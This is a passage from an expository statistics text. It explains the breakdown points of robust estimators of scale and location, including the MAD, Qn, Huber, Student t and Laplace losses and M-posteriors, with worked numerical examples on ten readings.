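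Some authors still leave collapse out of their analysis. *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) does so for one family of estimators, calling explosion the more important case. Others compute separate breakdown points for explosion and collapse. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) does this for angles, where spread has a finite maximum and explosion means that the estimate reaches it.

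### The standard deviation

The standard deviation of the ten readings is 0.47. Replacing 10.7 with 1000 raises it to 313. In general, replacing one of n readings with a distant value y makes the standard deviation roughly the distance from y to the other readings divided by √n, which grows without limit as y does. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which approaches 0 as the sample grows. Making the standard deviation collapse to zero would take nine replacements, because all ten readings would have to be equal.

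An outlier can inflate the standard deviation so much that the outlier itself goes undetected. A common rule flags any observation more than three standard deviations from the mean. The false reading of 1000 is only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean of 108.93. A reading of one billion would also be 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, because it would increase both the mean and the standard deviation. In a sample of ten, this rule can never flag any outlier.

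Rousseeuw's lecture slides *Robust Statistics* (2019) give an example with the logarithms of ten people's incomes. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. The tenth has a z-score of 2.8, but it scores 31.0 when the median and interquartile range replace the mean and standard deviation.

### The interquartile range and the MAD

The interquartile range is the distance between the upper and lower quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the data. For ten readings, Rousseeuw's version subtracts the second smallest from the second largest, here 10.6 − 9.5 = 1.1. Replacing 10.7 with a false reading of 1000 does not change this, but replacing 10.6 as well raises it to 990.5, so the breakdown point is 2/10. Other rules for locating the quartiles can require a third false reading in a sample this small, but the breakdown point approaches 1/4 in large samples under all of them.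 Making the interquartile range collapse to zero would take false readings in about half the data, because the whole middle half would have to be identical.

The median absolute deviation, or MAD, uses the median twice:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

The ten readings have a median of 10.0. Their distances from it, in order, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the MAD is 0.3. Replacing 10.7 with 1000 raises its distance from 0.7 to 990 and leaves the MAD at 0.3.

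If the opponent replaces the four smallest readings with 1000, the MAD rises only to 0.65. A fifth replacement causes explosion, raising the MAD to about 495. Five replacements can also cause collapse. If the opponent sets five readings equal to one of the other five, six of the ten are identical, so the median is their shared value and the MAD is zero. The breakdown point is therefore 5/10 for both explosion and collapse.

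When the sample size is odd, collapse takes one fewer bad reading than explosion. With eleven distinct readings, six identical values make the MAD zero, so the opponent only has to change five readings to match a sixth. The MAD's breakdown point is therefore ⌊n/2⌋/n when no values repeat. No estimate of spread that is unaffected by shifts and scales with the data can have a higher breakdown point. This follows from the general bound in the previous section, because stretching the data about any one observation leaves that observation in place.

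The limit of one half applies when contamination is measured by the share of observations replaced. Davies and Gather note that the MAD's breakdown point falls to 1/4 when contamination is measured by the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. If the opponent moves the quarter of the data just below the median and the quarter just above it onto the median itself, half the data have moved and the MAD is zero, but the curves before and after the move are never more than 1/4 apart.

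### Tied values

When a dataset has repeated values, fewer corrupted values are needed to bring the MAD down to zero, and sometimes none are. Rounded to whole numbers, the ten readings become one 9, seven 10s and two 11s. The median is 10, and more than half of the distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero too. An outlier test that divides each distance by the MAD would then place the 9 and both 11s infinitely far from the median.

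Let Δ be the largest share of observations that have the same value. The MAD collapses once about half the data are identical, so the opponent has to supply only the difference. In large samples, its breakdown point is

max(0, 1/2 − Δ)

The highest possible breakdown point for an estimator of this kind is (1 − Δ)/2, which falls half as fast as the MAD's as Δ grows. If 30% of the data are identical, the MAD breaks down at 20% contamination, while the bound is 35%. For the sample of eleven readings with five values of 1.3, the bound is 3/11. The other values are 1.0, 1.1, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, and the MAD is 0.2. Changing 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven readings identical and the MAD zero, so the MAD breaks down at 1/11.

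Davies and Gather repaired this by changing how much of the data the estimate must cover. The MAD is roughly the smallest distance λ such that half of the observations lie within λ of the median. Their modified version, MAD*, requires a larger share when there are ties:

MAD* = smallest λ such that the share of data within λ of the median is at least (1 + Δ(λ))/2

Here Δ(λ) is the largest share of identical observations within that interval. In the sample of eleven, the five tied observations raise the requirement from six observations to eight. The interval from 1.0 to 1.6 holds eight, so MAD* is 0.3. Changing one observation from 1.0 to 1.3 brings the number of tied observations to six and the requirement to nine. MAD* then becomes 0.4, while the ordinary MAD is zero.

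Adding more copies of 1.3 does not work against this estimator, because each copy also raises the requirement. The opponent does better to place false values extremely close to 1.3 but not equal to it. Three of these and the five genuine values of 1.3 make up the required eight, and the estimate shrinks towards zero. The breakdown point is 3/11, which equals the bound. The stricter requirement also makes explosion easier, but explosion still takes a share of (1 − Δ)/2 outliers, the same as collapse.

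Ruckdeschel and Horbenko worry less about ties. They note that samples with ties have probability zero if the data come from a continuous distribution, and that if ties do have positive probability, one may question whether to use the MAD at all. To keep unlikely samples from dominating the analysis, they propose averaging the finite-sample breakdown point over all the samples that the assumed distribution could produce. This average helps someone choosing a method in advance, but for a data set already rounded to a few distinct values, its own breakdown point is the relevant one.

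### Distances between pairs: Sn and Qn

The MAD resists outliers, but its efficiency (its precision on clean data compared with the best possible) is low. For normally distributed data its efficiency is 37%, so it needs about 2.7 times as many observations as the standard deviation for the same precision. It also measures distances on both sides of a single centre, which suits symmetric distributions best.

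Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two replacements in *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993). Both use distances between observations and need no estimate of the centre.

Sn takes the median distance from each observation to all the observations, and then the median of those medians. With ten readings, it takes the sixth smallest distance from each reading, counting the zero distance to itself, and then the fifth smallest of the ten results. This gives 0.4 for the clean readings and 0.5 after 1000 replaces 10.7. With four false readings, the sixth smallest distance from each of the six genuine ones is no larger than its distance to the farthest genuine reading, so Sn stays bounded. A fifth false reading leaves only five genuine ones, so the sixth smallest distance can be arbitrarily large and the breakdown point is 5/10.

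Qn sorts the distances between all pairs of readings and takes the one about a quarter of the way up the list. Its exact position is k = h(h − 1)/2, where h = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. Ten readings give 45 pairs, so h = 6 and k = 15. The fifteenth smallest distance is 0.4, with or without the false reading of 1000.

Taking the value a quarter of the way up the list balances explosion against collapse. Suppose Qn used the value a share q of the way up, and a share ε of a large sample is bad.

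- If the bad observations are far from everything, including each other, only pairs of two genuine observations have bounded distances. These make up (1 − ε)² of the pairs, so the estimate explodes when (1 − ε)² falls to q, at ε = 1 − √q.
- If the bad observations are all identical, ε² of the pairs have distance zero, so the estimate collapses when ε² reaches q, at ε = √q.

The two shares are equal when √q = 1/2, which gives q = 1/4 and a breakdown point of 1/2. The median of the pairwise distances (q = 1/2) explodes at an outlier share of 0.29, which is also the breakdown point of the Hodges–Lehmann estimate.

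| Estimator | Ten readings | With 1000 for 10.7 | Breakdown point, ten readings | Limit for large samples | Efficiency, normal data | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 313 | 1/10 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Interquartile range | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2/10 | 0.25 | 37% | 0.741 |
| MAD | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5/10 | 0.50 | 37% | 1.483 |
| Sn | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5/10 | 0.50 | 58% | 1.193 |
| Qn | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5/10 | 0.50 | 82% | 2.219 |

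The multiplier in the last column makes each estimator agree with the standard deviation on large normal samples, and small samples need a further correction. Software does not always include it, so Rousseeuw advises checking.

Qn looks best in the table, but it reacts more strongly than the MAD to a few outliers. By Rousseeuw's figures for normal data, outliers making up 1% of the sample can raise the MAD by about 1.2% and Qn by about 2.1%. The gain in efficiency seems worth that for most uses. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the sample size, but an algorithm that avoids listing them all runs in O(n log n) time. *Exact Online Qn Estimation* (2026) deals with computing Qn repeatedly over a moving window of a data stream, as in intensive-care monitoring.

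### M-estimators of scale

The standard deviation and the MAD both belong to a larger family, the M-estimators of scale. Suppose for simplicity that the centre is known and already subtracted from the data (estimating centre and spread together brings further complications). An M-estimator of scale is the value σ that solves

(1/n) Σ ρ(xᵢ/σ) = b

The function ρ is 0 at zero, symmetric, and never decreases as its argument moves away from zero. The constant b is the value the average must equal. With ρ(t) = t² and b = 1, σ is the root mean square, which is the standard deviation for a known centre. If ρ(t) is 0 when |t| ≤ 1 and 1 otherwise, and b = 1/2, then σ is the median of the absolute values, which is the MAD.

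Let the maximum of ρ be 1, and let a share ε of the data be bad. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which the bad data can make σ arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero.

1. For a huge σ, every genuine ratio xᵢ/σ is close to zero and contributes almost nothing to the average. Bad observations that are larger still contribute 1 each, so the average is at most about ε. It can reach b only if ε is at least b. The estimate therefore explodes at a share of b.
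2. For a tiny σ, every genuine ratio is huge and contributes 1, unless the observation lies exactly at the centre. Bad observations at the centre contribute 0, so the average is at least about 1 − ε. It can come down to b only if ε is at least 1 − b. The estimate therefore collapses at a share of 1 − b.

The breakdown point is the smaller of the two:

ε* = min(b, 1 − b)

When the maximum of ρ is 1, the breakdown point is at most one half, reached at b = 1/2. With a lower b, it takes fewer outliers to make the estimate explode, and with a higher b, it takes fewer to make it collapse. If the maximum of ρ is some other finite number, b/ρ(∞) replaces b. If ρ has no maximum, one observation can contribute any amount and the breakdown point is 0, as for the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. Genton and Rousseeuw (1995), in *The change-of-variance function of M-estimators of scale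 under general contamination*, show that even a tiny share of outliers has an unbounded effect on the estimate for ρ(t) = |t|^q with any q above zero, so a slower-growing power does not help.

Ke and Avella Medina take logarithms, which makes the asymmetry easier to see. Since log|x/σ| = log|x| − log σ, estimating the spread σ becomes estimating a centre, log σ. A far outlier pulls the estimate up with a force of at most 1 − b, and an observation at zero pulls it down with a force of b. When b is small, each far outlier pulls much harder than a genuine observation can pull back, so a small share of outliers is enough to break the estimate.

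In practice, b depends on ρ, because the estimate should equal the true standard deviation when the data are normal. Huber's scale estimator uses squares up to a cut-off c and a constant beyond it, so ρ(t) = min(t², c²)/c². The required b is then 0.52 for c = 1, 0.23 for c = 2 and 0.11 for c = 3. The corresponding breakdown points are 0.48, by collapse, and 0.23 and 0.11, both by explosion.

With c = 2 and a known centre of 10, the ten readings give an estimate of 0.47, the same as the standard deviation. Replacing the reading of 10.7 with 1000 raises the estimate to 0.54. Two false readings can raise it to at most 1.29. Three distant readings would contribute 0.3 to the average if σ stayed small, which is more than the target of 0.23, so the equation balances only if σ grows with those readings. Three readings of 1000 give an estimate of about 565.

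A larger cut-off uses clean data more efficiently but lowers the breakdown point. Croux (1994), in *Efficient high-breakdown M-estimators of scale*, showed that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Some M-estimators of scale combine a breakdown point of one half with an efficiency as close to 100% as one likes on normal data, although the well-known ones are rather inefficient.

High efficiency does not limit the error that outliers cause below the breakdown point. In *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale*, Martin and Zamar looked for the M-estimator with the smallest worst-case error for positive data with a given share of contamination. This estimator is always one of the ordered observations multiplied by a constant, and it becomes the median as the share approaches one half. The median of absolute distances from a known centre is the MAD, which therefore gives the best protection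 of this kind against heavy contamination, despite its low efficiency.

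## How the loss derived from a likelihood fixes the breakdown point

The analyst can choose the function ρ in the previous section's scale estimators. The loss used to estimate a centre, however, often comes from an assumed distribution of the data, and the tails of that distribution largely determine the breakdown point.

### From a density to a loss

Suppose the errors around an unknown centre μ have density f, so that an observation x has density f(x − μ). The likelihood of a value of μ is the product of these densities over all the observations, and maximum likelihood picks the μ with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the largest value into the smallest. The estimate therefore minimises

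Σ ρ(xᵢ − μ), with ρ(r) = −log f(r)

The normal density with a standard deviation of 1 is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so its loss is r²/2 plus a constant, which does not affect where the minimum is. The Cauchy density is proportional to 1/(1 + r²) and gives the loss log(1 + r²), again up to a constant. An estimator that minimises a sum of losses is an M-estimator, whether or not the loss comes from a density.

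The score function ψ is the derivative of ρ. At the minimum the derivative of the sum is zero, so

Σ ψ(xᵢ − μ) = 0

Each observation pulls the estimate towards itself with force ψ(r), and the estimate lies where the pulls cancel. The table lists six common losses for r ≥ 0. All six are symmetric, so −r has the same loss as r and the opposite pull. The fourth column uses c = 1 and ν = 3.

| Loss | ρ(r) | ψ(r) | Pull from 990 away | Breakdown point, scale known |
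|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | r²/2 | r | 990 | 1/n |
| Huber | r²/2 up to c, then cr − c²/2 | r up to c, then c | 1 | 1/2 |
| Student t | ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + r²/ν) | (ν + 1)r/(ν + r²) | 0.004 | 1/2 |
| Cauchy | log(1 + r²) | 2r/(1 + r²) | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| Welsch | (c²/2)(1 − exp(−r²/c²)) | r · exp(−r²/c²) | 0 | typically just under 1/2 |
| Tukey | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) up to c, then c²/6 | r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | 0 | typically just under 1/2 |

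The analyst chooses the cut-off c. The degrees of freedom ν of the Student t distribution control how heavy its tails are. At ν = 1 the distribution is the Cauchy, and as ν grows it approaches the normal.

The heavier the tails of the assumed density, the less a distant observation pulls the estimate. Normal tails fall so fast that a distant observation is nearly impossible unless the centre moves towards it, so its pull grows with distance. Huber's loss corresponds to a density with a normal middle and exponential tails, and the pull levels off at c. The tails of the Student t fall only as a power of r, and the pull fades to zero as r grows, which makes the loss redescending. The Welsch and Tukey losses are also redescending, but they do not come from any density because they level off at a finite height, so exp(−ρ) stays above a positive constant and the area under it is infinite.

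### Why a bounded pull gives one half

Assume for now that the scale is known, so r is already scaled. If the loss ρ is symmetric and convex, and its score has a finite limit B, then it has the same breakdown point as the median. Examples are Huber's loss, with B = c, and the absolute error, with B = 1.

1. Because ρ is convex, ψ never decreases, and because ρ is symmetric, ψ(−r) = −ψ(r). No observation can pull harder than B in either direction.
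2. Replace m of the n readings with arbitrary values. Together they pull the estimate upwards with a force of at most mB.
3. Pick a small number δ. There is a distance κ beyond which every reading pulls with a force of at least (1 − δ)B. If the estimate were more than κ above the largest genuine reading, the n − m genuine readings would pull it down with a force of at least (n − m)(1 − δ)B.
4. If m is below n/2, some δ is small enough that (n − m)(1 − δ) exceeds m. The downward pull then wins, so the estimate cannot be there.
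5. The same argument works below the smallest genuine reading. The estimate stays within κ of the genuine readings wherever the false ones lie.

The breakdown point is therefore at least one half, and no translation-equivariant estimator can have a higher one than the median's ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* proves the result this way, following Huber's 1981 book.

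With Huber's loss at c = 1, the estimate from the ten clean readings is their mean, 10.0, because all ten lie within 1 of it. Replacing 10.7 with 1000 moves the estimate to (89.3 + 1)/9 = 10.03, because the false reading's pull is capped at 1. Replacing it with one billion gives the same estimate. If the opponent replaces the smallest readings with huge values, one false reading shifts the estimate by 0.20, two by 0.41, three by 0.66 and four by 0.98. With five, the upward and downward pulls are both 5 everywhere between 11.7 and just below the false readings, so the estimate can lie anywhere in that range.

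Ke and Avella Medina use the same balance of pulls to count the false readings needed for a given finite shift. Here, m false readings can raise the estimate by 0.5 if they can match the combined downward pull on a centre at 10.5 from the readings left after the m smallest are dropped. With m = 2, the remaining eight pull down with a force of 2.7, which two false readings cannot match. With m = 3, the remaining seven pull down with a force of only 1.9, which three false readings can match.

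### Unequal pulls and quantiles

If the loss is convex but not symmetric, the two directions can have different limits. Let η be the smaller limit divided by the larger. Nagy derives the asymptotic breakdown point as

ε* = η/(1 + η)

which is one half only when the two limits are equal. The main example is the loss that targets the quantile t, the value with a share t of the data below it:

ρ(r) = t·r for r ≥ 0, and (1 − t)·(−r) for r < 0

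Readings above the estimate pull it up with force t, and readings below pull it down with force 1 − t. If a share ε of the data goes to plus infinity, it pulls with tε against at most (1 − t)(1 − ε) from the genuine data, and the estimate escapes at ε = 1 − t. False data at minus infinity need a share of t. The breakdown point is the smaller of the two:

ε* = min(t, 1 − t)

The breakdown point is one half for the median but one tenth for the 90th percentile, so people who use the quantile loss to forecast extremes lose much of its protection against outliers on the side they care about. In the ten readings, any value between 10.6 and 10.7 minimises the loss for t = 0.9. If 1000 replaces 10.7, any value between 10.6 and 1000 minimises it.

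### Losses whose pull fades

The proof for convex losses does not work for redescending ones, because genuine readings far from the estimate have almost no influence on it. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that the breakdown point is still one half if the loss grows without limit, as the Cauchy and Student t losses do. If the loss levels off, the breakdown point is typically slightly less than one half.

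The argument for unlimited losses compares total losses instead of pulls. Suppose that ρ(x + y) ≤ ρ(x) + ρ(y) for all x and y. (The Cauchy loss satisfies this up to a constant, which does not affect the result.) Put the origin somewhere among the genuine readings and move the estimate from 0 to a distant point θ. The loss of a genuine reading xᵢ rises by at least ρ(θ) − 2ρ(xᵢ), and the loss of a false reading falls by at most ρ(θ). The total therefore changes by at least

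(n − 2m)·ρ(θ) − 2Σρ(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the genuine readings. If m is below n/2 and ρ has no upper limit, this is positive for every θ far enough away, so the minimum cannot be there.

A theorem in *On M and P estimators that have breakdown point equal to 1/2* uses this inequality and holds in any number of dimensions. It also shows that if a loss has a breakdown point of one half, then for any fixed y, the difference ρ(x + y) − ρ(x) must stay below some finite limit for all x. The squared loss does not meet this condition, because (x + y)² − x² = 2xy + y² grows with x.

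When the loss has a ceiling, the ordinary scatter of the genuine data starts to matter. Rescale the loss so that its ceiling is 1, and suppose m false readings sit together far away. An estimate placed on them has a total loss of n − m, because every genuine reading costs 1. An estimate among the genuine readings costs m for the false ones plus A, the smallest total loss that any centre can give the genuine ones. The false cluster wins if

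m + A > n − m

With an unlimited loss, a distant enough cluster makes A negligible. Here A counts in full.

With Tukey's loss and c = 1, the opponent can move the estimate to 1000 by setting the four middle readings (9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2) to 1000. The other six are so scattered that A is 3.2. The total loss is 7.2 if the estimate stays near them and 6 if it moves to 1000, so it moves. Three false readings are never enough to do this, so the breakdown point is 4/10. If the opponent replaces the four smallest readings instead, A is only 1.2 and the estimate stays near the other six. With c = 2, about four standard deviations, the breakdown point returns to 5/10.

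Because of this dependence on the sample, the replacement and addition breakdown points, which usually agree in large samples, differ here. Replacing readings can remove the central ones and leave the rest more scattered, which adding readings cannot do. Li and Zhang (1998), in *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators*, proved that for bounded losses the replacement breakdown point converges to a smaller value than the addition breakdown point.

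In ordinary use, the breakdown point falls only slightly below 1/2. If the contamination is a mixture, the inequality above gives a breakdown point of (1 − a)/(2 − a), where a is the average loss of the genuine data as a share of the ceiling. For normal data and Tukey's loss with the usual cut-off of 4.685 standard deviations, a is 0.12 and the breakdown point is 0.47. Chen and Tyler (2004), in *On the finite sample breakdown points of redescending M-estimates of location*, divided the residuals by the MAD and found a lower bound close to 0.49 in many common cases. An improvement is expected, because outliers inflate the MAD, which widens the loss and reduces a.

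### The global minimum and the one the algorithm finds

These results apply to the global minimum of the total loss. A convex loss has no other minima, but a redescending loss can have several, and an algorithm that moves downhill from a starting value may stop at the wrong one.

With the Cauchy loss, a scale of 1 and one reading of 1000, the total loss near 10 is about 15. The loss has another minimum at 999.99, where the nine distant readings pull the estimate away with a combined force of only 0.02 and the false reading pulls it back. The total loss there is about 124, far above the global minimum, but a search that starts at 1000 will stay there. One false reading is enough to cause this, though the theorem guarantees protection against four. Starting from the median avoids the problem in this example.

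Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, report that in regression the global minimum of the loss can remain stable with almost 50% contamination while another solution of the same estimating equations goes to infinity after a single observation moves.

### Fitting the scale as well

Setting the cut-off c and the unit of r requires a known spread. In practice, the spread usually has to be estimated from the same data, and there are two common ways to do this.

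One option is to estimate the spread separately with a robust method and divide the residuals by it. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* proves that for convex losses with a bounded score, dividing by the MAD gives the same breakdown point as the median. As long as most readings are genuine, the MAD is at most the range of those readings, so the estimate can move only a limited distance outside that range. If ties make the MAD zero, the proof sets the estimate equal to the median, which lies within that range.

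The other way is to fit the centre and the scale s together by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

Σ [ρ((xᵢ − μ)/s) + log s]

The log s term comes from the density, which becomes lower as it becomes wider. Without it, a huge s would make every residual tiny and the fit would look perfect. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

(1/n) Σ rᵢ ψ(rᵢ) = 1, with rᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/s

This is the equation of an M-estimator of scale, with function r·ψ(r) and target 1. A bounded ψ is no longer enough to prevent breakdown, because a single outlier can make the scale estimate arbitrarily large if r·ψ(r) is unbounded.

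Huber's loss limits the pull of any reading to c, but r·ψ(r) equals c·r for large r and so has no limit. With c = 1 and the reading 10.7 replaced by 1000, fitting the centre and scale together gives a centre of about 21 and a scale of about 99, whereas fixing the scale at 1 gives a centre of 10.03. As the false reading grows, the jointly fitted scale grows to about a tenth of its size and the centre to about a ninetieth, so the joint fit breaks down with one bad reading in ten, even though Huber's loss has a breakdown point of one half when the scale is known.

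If the loss ρ is bounded, fitting the scale s jointly with the other parameters fails even on clean data. As s shrinks towards zero, the sum of the ρ terms stays below a fixed limit while the log s terms decrease without bound, so the fit always drives s to zero. Tukey's loss is bounded, so it needs a separate estimate of scale.

### The Student t

For the Student t, the quantity in the scale equation is

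r·ψ(r) = (ν + 1)·r²/(ν + r²)

It rises from 0 at the centre towards ν + 1 and never passes it. Suppose first that the centre is known. A far outlier contributes at most ν + 1 to an average that has to equal 1, so by the rule for M-estimators of scale in the previous section, the scale explodes at

ε = 1/(ν + 1)

By the same rule, collapse occurs at ε = ν/(ν + 1). For ν of at least 1, explosion occurs at the same or a smaller share of outliers, so the breakdown point is 1/(ν + 1). For ν below 1, collapse occurs first, so the breakdown point is ν/(ν + 1). The breakdown point is therefore highest for the Cauchy (ν = 1), where it equals 1/2.

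With ν = 3 and the centre fixed at 10, the ten readings give a scale of 0.38. Replacing the two largest readings with 1000 raises it to 0.81. The two false readings contribute at most 0.8 to the average, which must equal 1, and the other eight supply the rest. Replacing a third reading with 1000 raises that maximum to 1.2, and the scale rises to 256.

| Loss in the joint fit | Limit of r·ψ(r) | Breakdown point for large samples |
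|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 0 |
| Huber | none | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Cauchy (Student t, ν = 1) | 2 | 0.50 |

Fixing the centre shortened the derivation but did not change the answer. In *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*, Dümbgen and Tyler derived the exact breakdown point of the joint fit of centre and scatter under contamination by mixtures, for data with q columns and ν of at least 1. For data from a smooth distribution it is 1/(q + ν), which is 1/(ν + 1) for a single column. They also cite a 1976 result of Ricardo Maronna that no M-estimator of centre and scatter of this general kind has a breakdown point above 1/(q + 1), which is the value for the Cauchy fit (ν = 1). With ten columns, even the Cauchy fit tolerates only about 9% contamination. In *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, He,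 Simpson and Wang likewise found that the Cauchy score gives the highest breakdown point, one half, in a related class of regression estimators.

Mizera and Müller describe a 1975 result by John Copas that, when the Cauchy's scale is fitted jointly with its centre, the equations for the two have a single solution unless the data are split equally between two points. Later work showed that this solution is the global minimum and extended the result to every ν of at least 1. The false minimum at 999.99 exists only because the scale was held at 1. The result does not hold for regression.

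Many analysts also estimate ν from the data, hoping that the fit will adapt to the outliers. The thesis chapter *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* examines how this changes the influence function, which measures the effect of a tiny share of contamination. An outlier has a bounded effect on the centre and the scale when ν is fixed, but estimating ν makes the effect on the scale and on ν itself unbounded, because the equation for ν contains the logarithm of the squared residual. The effect on the centre stays bounded, but the effect on the centre's estimated variance generally does not. A logarithm grows slowly, so the damage from one realistic outlier may be small. Still, the formula 1/(ν + 1) assumes a fixed ν, and choosing ν in advance seems better if protection is the aim.

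### Posteriors

A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the centre. It combines the likelihood with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, allow any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood, so that the posterior density at μ is proportional to

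π(μ) · exp(−Σ ρ(xᵢ − μ))

where π is the prior. They define the posterior breakdown point as the smallest share of observations whose replacement can move the posterior arbitrarily far from the original one. Their measure of distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root mean square distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation would not suit the definition, because it never exceeds 1. The Wasserstein distance can become infinite only if the posterior's mean or variance does, so the proofs need to track only those two numbers.

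With the Gaussian loss and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by n + 1. Replacing 10.7 with y makes it (89.3 + y)/11, so one bad reading can move it arbitrarily far and the breakdown point is 1/n.

For symmetric convex losses with a bounded score, the breakdown point depends on the prior. A flat prior, which favours no value over any other, gives a breakdown point of one half. Huber had already found the same value in 1984 for the mean of such a posterior, which he called a P-estimator. A prior with exponential tails pulls the posterior towards the prior's centre with a bounded force, like a few extra genuine readings, so the breakdown point can be above one half in small samples but approaches one half as n grows.

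If the tails of the prior are lighter than exponential, the posterior cannot break down. A normal prior, for example, pulls harder the further the centre moves from the prior mean, while n readings together can pull with at most nB. Take Huber's loss with c = 1 and a normal prior with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and replace all ten readings with one billion. The readings pull with a total force of 10, which the prior balances when the centre reaches 20, so the posterior settles there. With a hundred such readings it would settle at 110. The posterior can therefore be badly wrong without formally breaking down. Like clipping, such a prior also removes translation equivariance, because the prior does not move when someone adds a constant to every reading.

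Redescending losses that grow without limit have a posterior breakdown point of at least one half under a mild condition on the prior, and exactly one half if the prior is flat. The quantile loss with a flat prior has a breakdown point of min(t, 1 − t), as before. Using the quantile loss is different from taking a quantile of the posterior. With Huber's loss and a flat prior, every posterior quantile, including the 99th percentile, has a breakdown point of at least one half because the whole posterior stays near the genuine data.

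With a flat prior, a loss that has a ceiling gives no posterior, because the density does not fall to zero far away and so has infinite area. With a proper prior of finite variance, the posterior exists but cannot break down. If no observation can add more than C to the total loss, n observations can change the weight of one value of μ relative to another by only a limited factor, so the posterior mean and variance stay finite even if every observation is false. Marusic and colleagues regard this as a defect because it "prevents the M-posterior from reporting catastrophic failures", and they recommend only robust losses that grow without limit and correspond to a density. This rules out Tukey's loss for posteriors, although it works well for ordinary estimation with a separate robust scale.

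## Why the Laplace loss is said to have a high breakdown point

Fitting a Laplace distribution by maximum likelihood gives a centre with the highest breakdown point that a translation-equivariant estimator can have, but a scale with the lowest possible one. The claim that the Laplace loss has a high breakdown point is therefore true only of the centre.

### The median and the average distance from it

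The Laplace density with centre μ and scale s is

p(y) = (1/(2s)) · exp(−|y − μ|/s)

Taking the negative logarithm and adding up over n observations gives the total loss:

n·log(2s) + (1/s)·Σ|yᵢ − μ|

1. The centre enters only through the sum of distances Σ|yᵢ − μ|, so the best μ is the same for every s. Raising μ slightly increases its distance from every reading below it and reduces its distance from every reading above it by the same amount. The sum therefore falls as long as more readings lie above μ than below, and it is smallest at the median. For the ten readings, any μ between 9.9 and 10.1 gives the minimum of 3.8, and the usual convention picks the midpoint, 10.0.
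2. With μ at the median, let S be the sum of distances. The derivative of the total loss with respect to s is n/s − S/s², which is zero at s = S/n. The best scale is therefore the mean absolute deviation from the median, here 3.8/10 = 0.38.

*The Variance-Gamma Process for Option Pricing* (2025) proves the same pair of formulas for modelling returns on financial assets. It also compares the median with the mean when the data follow a Laplace distribution. For such data, the variance of the mean in large samples is twice that of the median, so the median is both more robust and more precise.

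If a false reading y replaces 10.7, the median stays at 10.0 for any y above 10.1. The other nine distances add up to 3.1, so the scale is (3.1 + |y − 10|)/10, which grows without limit as y increases.

| Last reading | Laplace centre | Laplace scale | Standard deviation | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (genuine) | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 0.81 | 1.66 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.31 | 28.5 | 0.3 |
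| 1000 | 10.0 | 99.31 | 313 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 999.31 | 3159 | 0.3 |

The centre's breakdown point is 5/10, and the scale's is 1/10. In large samples they approach 1/2 and 0. The Laplace scale reacts less to an outlier than the standard deviation does. An outlier at distance D adds about D/n to the Laplace scale, but it raises the standard deviation to about D/√n. This is an advantage when outliers are moderate, and it helps to explain why experiments often favour the Laplace loss. It does not change the scale's breakdown point, because D has no upper limit.

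The mean absolute deviation and the median absolute deviation are both abbreviated MAD, and confusing them turns a breakdown point of 1/n into one half. CRAN's *Introduction to robscale*, which describes a package for the statistical language R, makes a similar mistake. It correctly lists the average deviation from the median at 1/n, but it lists the Gini mean difference, the average distance between all pairs of readings, at 29.3%. That is the breakdown point of the median of those distances. A single outlier can break down the average. In the document's own example, adding one recording error of 200 to eight readings near 2.2 raises the Gini estimate from 0.18 to 39.1.

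### Why the centre survives and the scale does not

The Laplace loss is |r| + log(2s), where r = (y − μ)/s is the scaled residual. Its score ψ(r) is 1 for readings above the centre and −1 for readings below it, so no reading can pull harder on the centre than any other. As the previous section showed, the scale depends on r·ψ(r), which for this loss is |r| and has no upper limit.

*Maximum likelihood characterization of distributions* (2012) gives the score for the scale as 1 − |r|, which is at most 1 but has no lower bound. At the best scale, the scores of all readings sum to zero. A reading at the centre contributes 1, which favours a smaller scale, and a distant reading contributes a large negative number, which favours a larger one. One distant reading can therefore outweigh any number of central ones.

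The same imbalance makes the estimate hard to collapse. As s shrinks towards zero, |r| goes to infinity for every reading that is not at the centre, so a single such reading keeps s away from zero. The opponent has to make all ten readings equal, which takes nine replacements. The manual of the robscale package, *Accelerated Estimation of Robust Location and Scale* (Dittrich, 2026), gives the two breakdown points as 1/n for explosion and (n − 1)/n for collapse. The package uses the mean absolute deviation as a fallback when the MAD collapses to zero. For example, rounding the ten readings to whole numbers makes the MAD zero, while the mean absolute deviation is 0.3.

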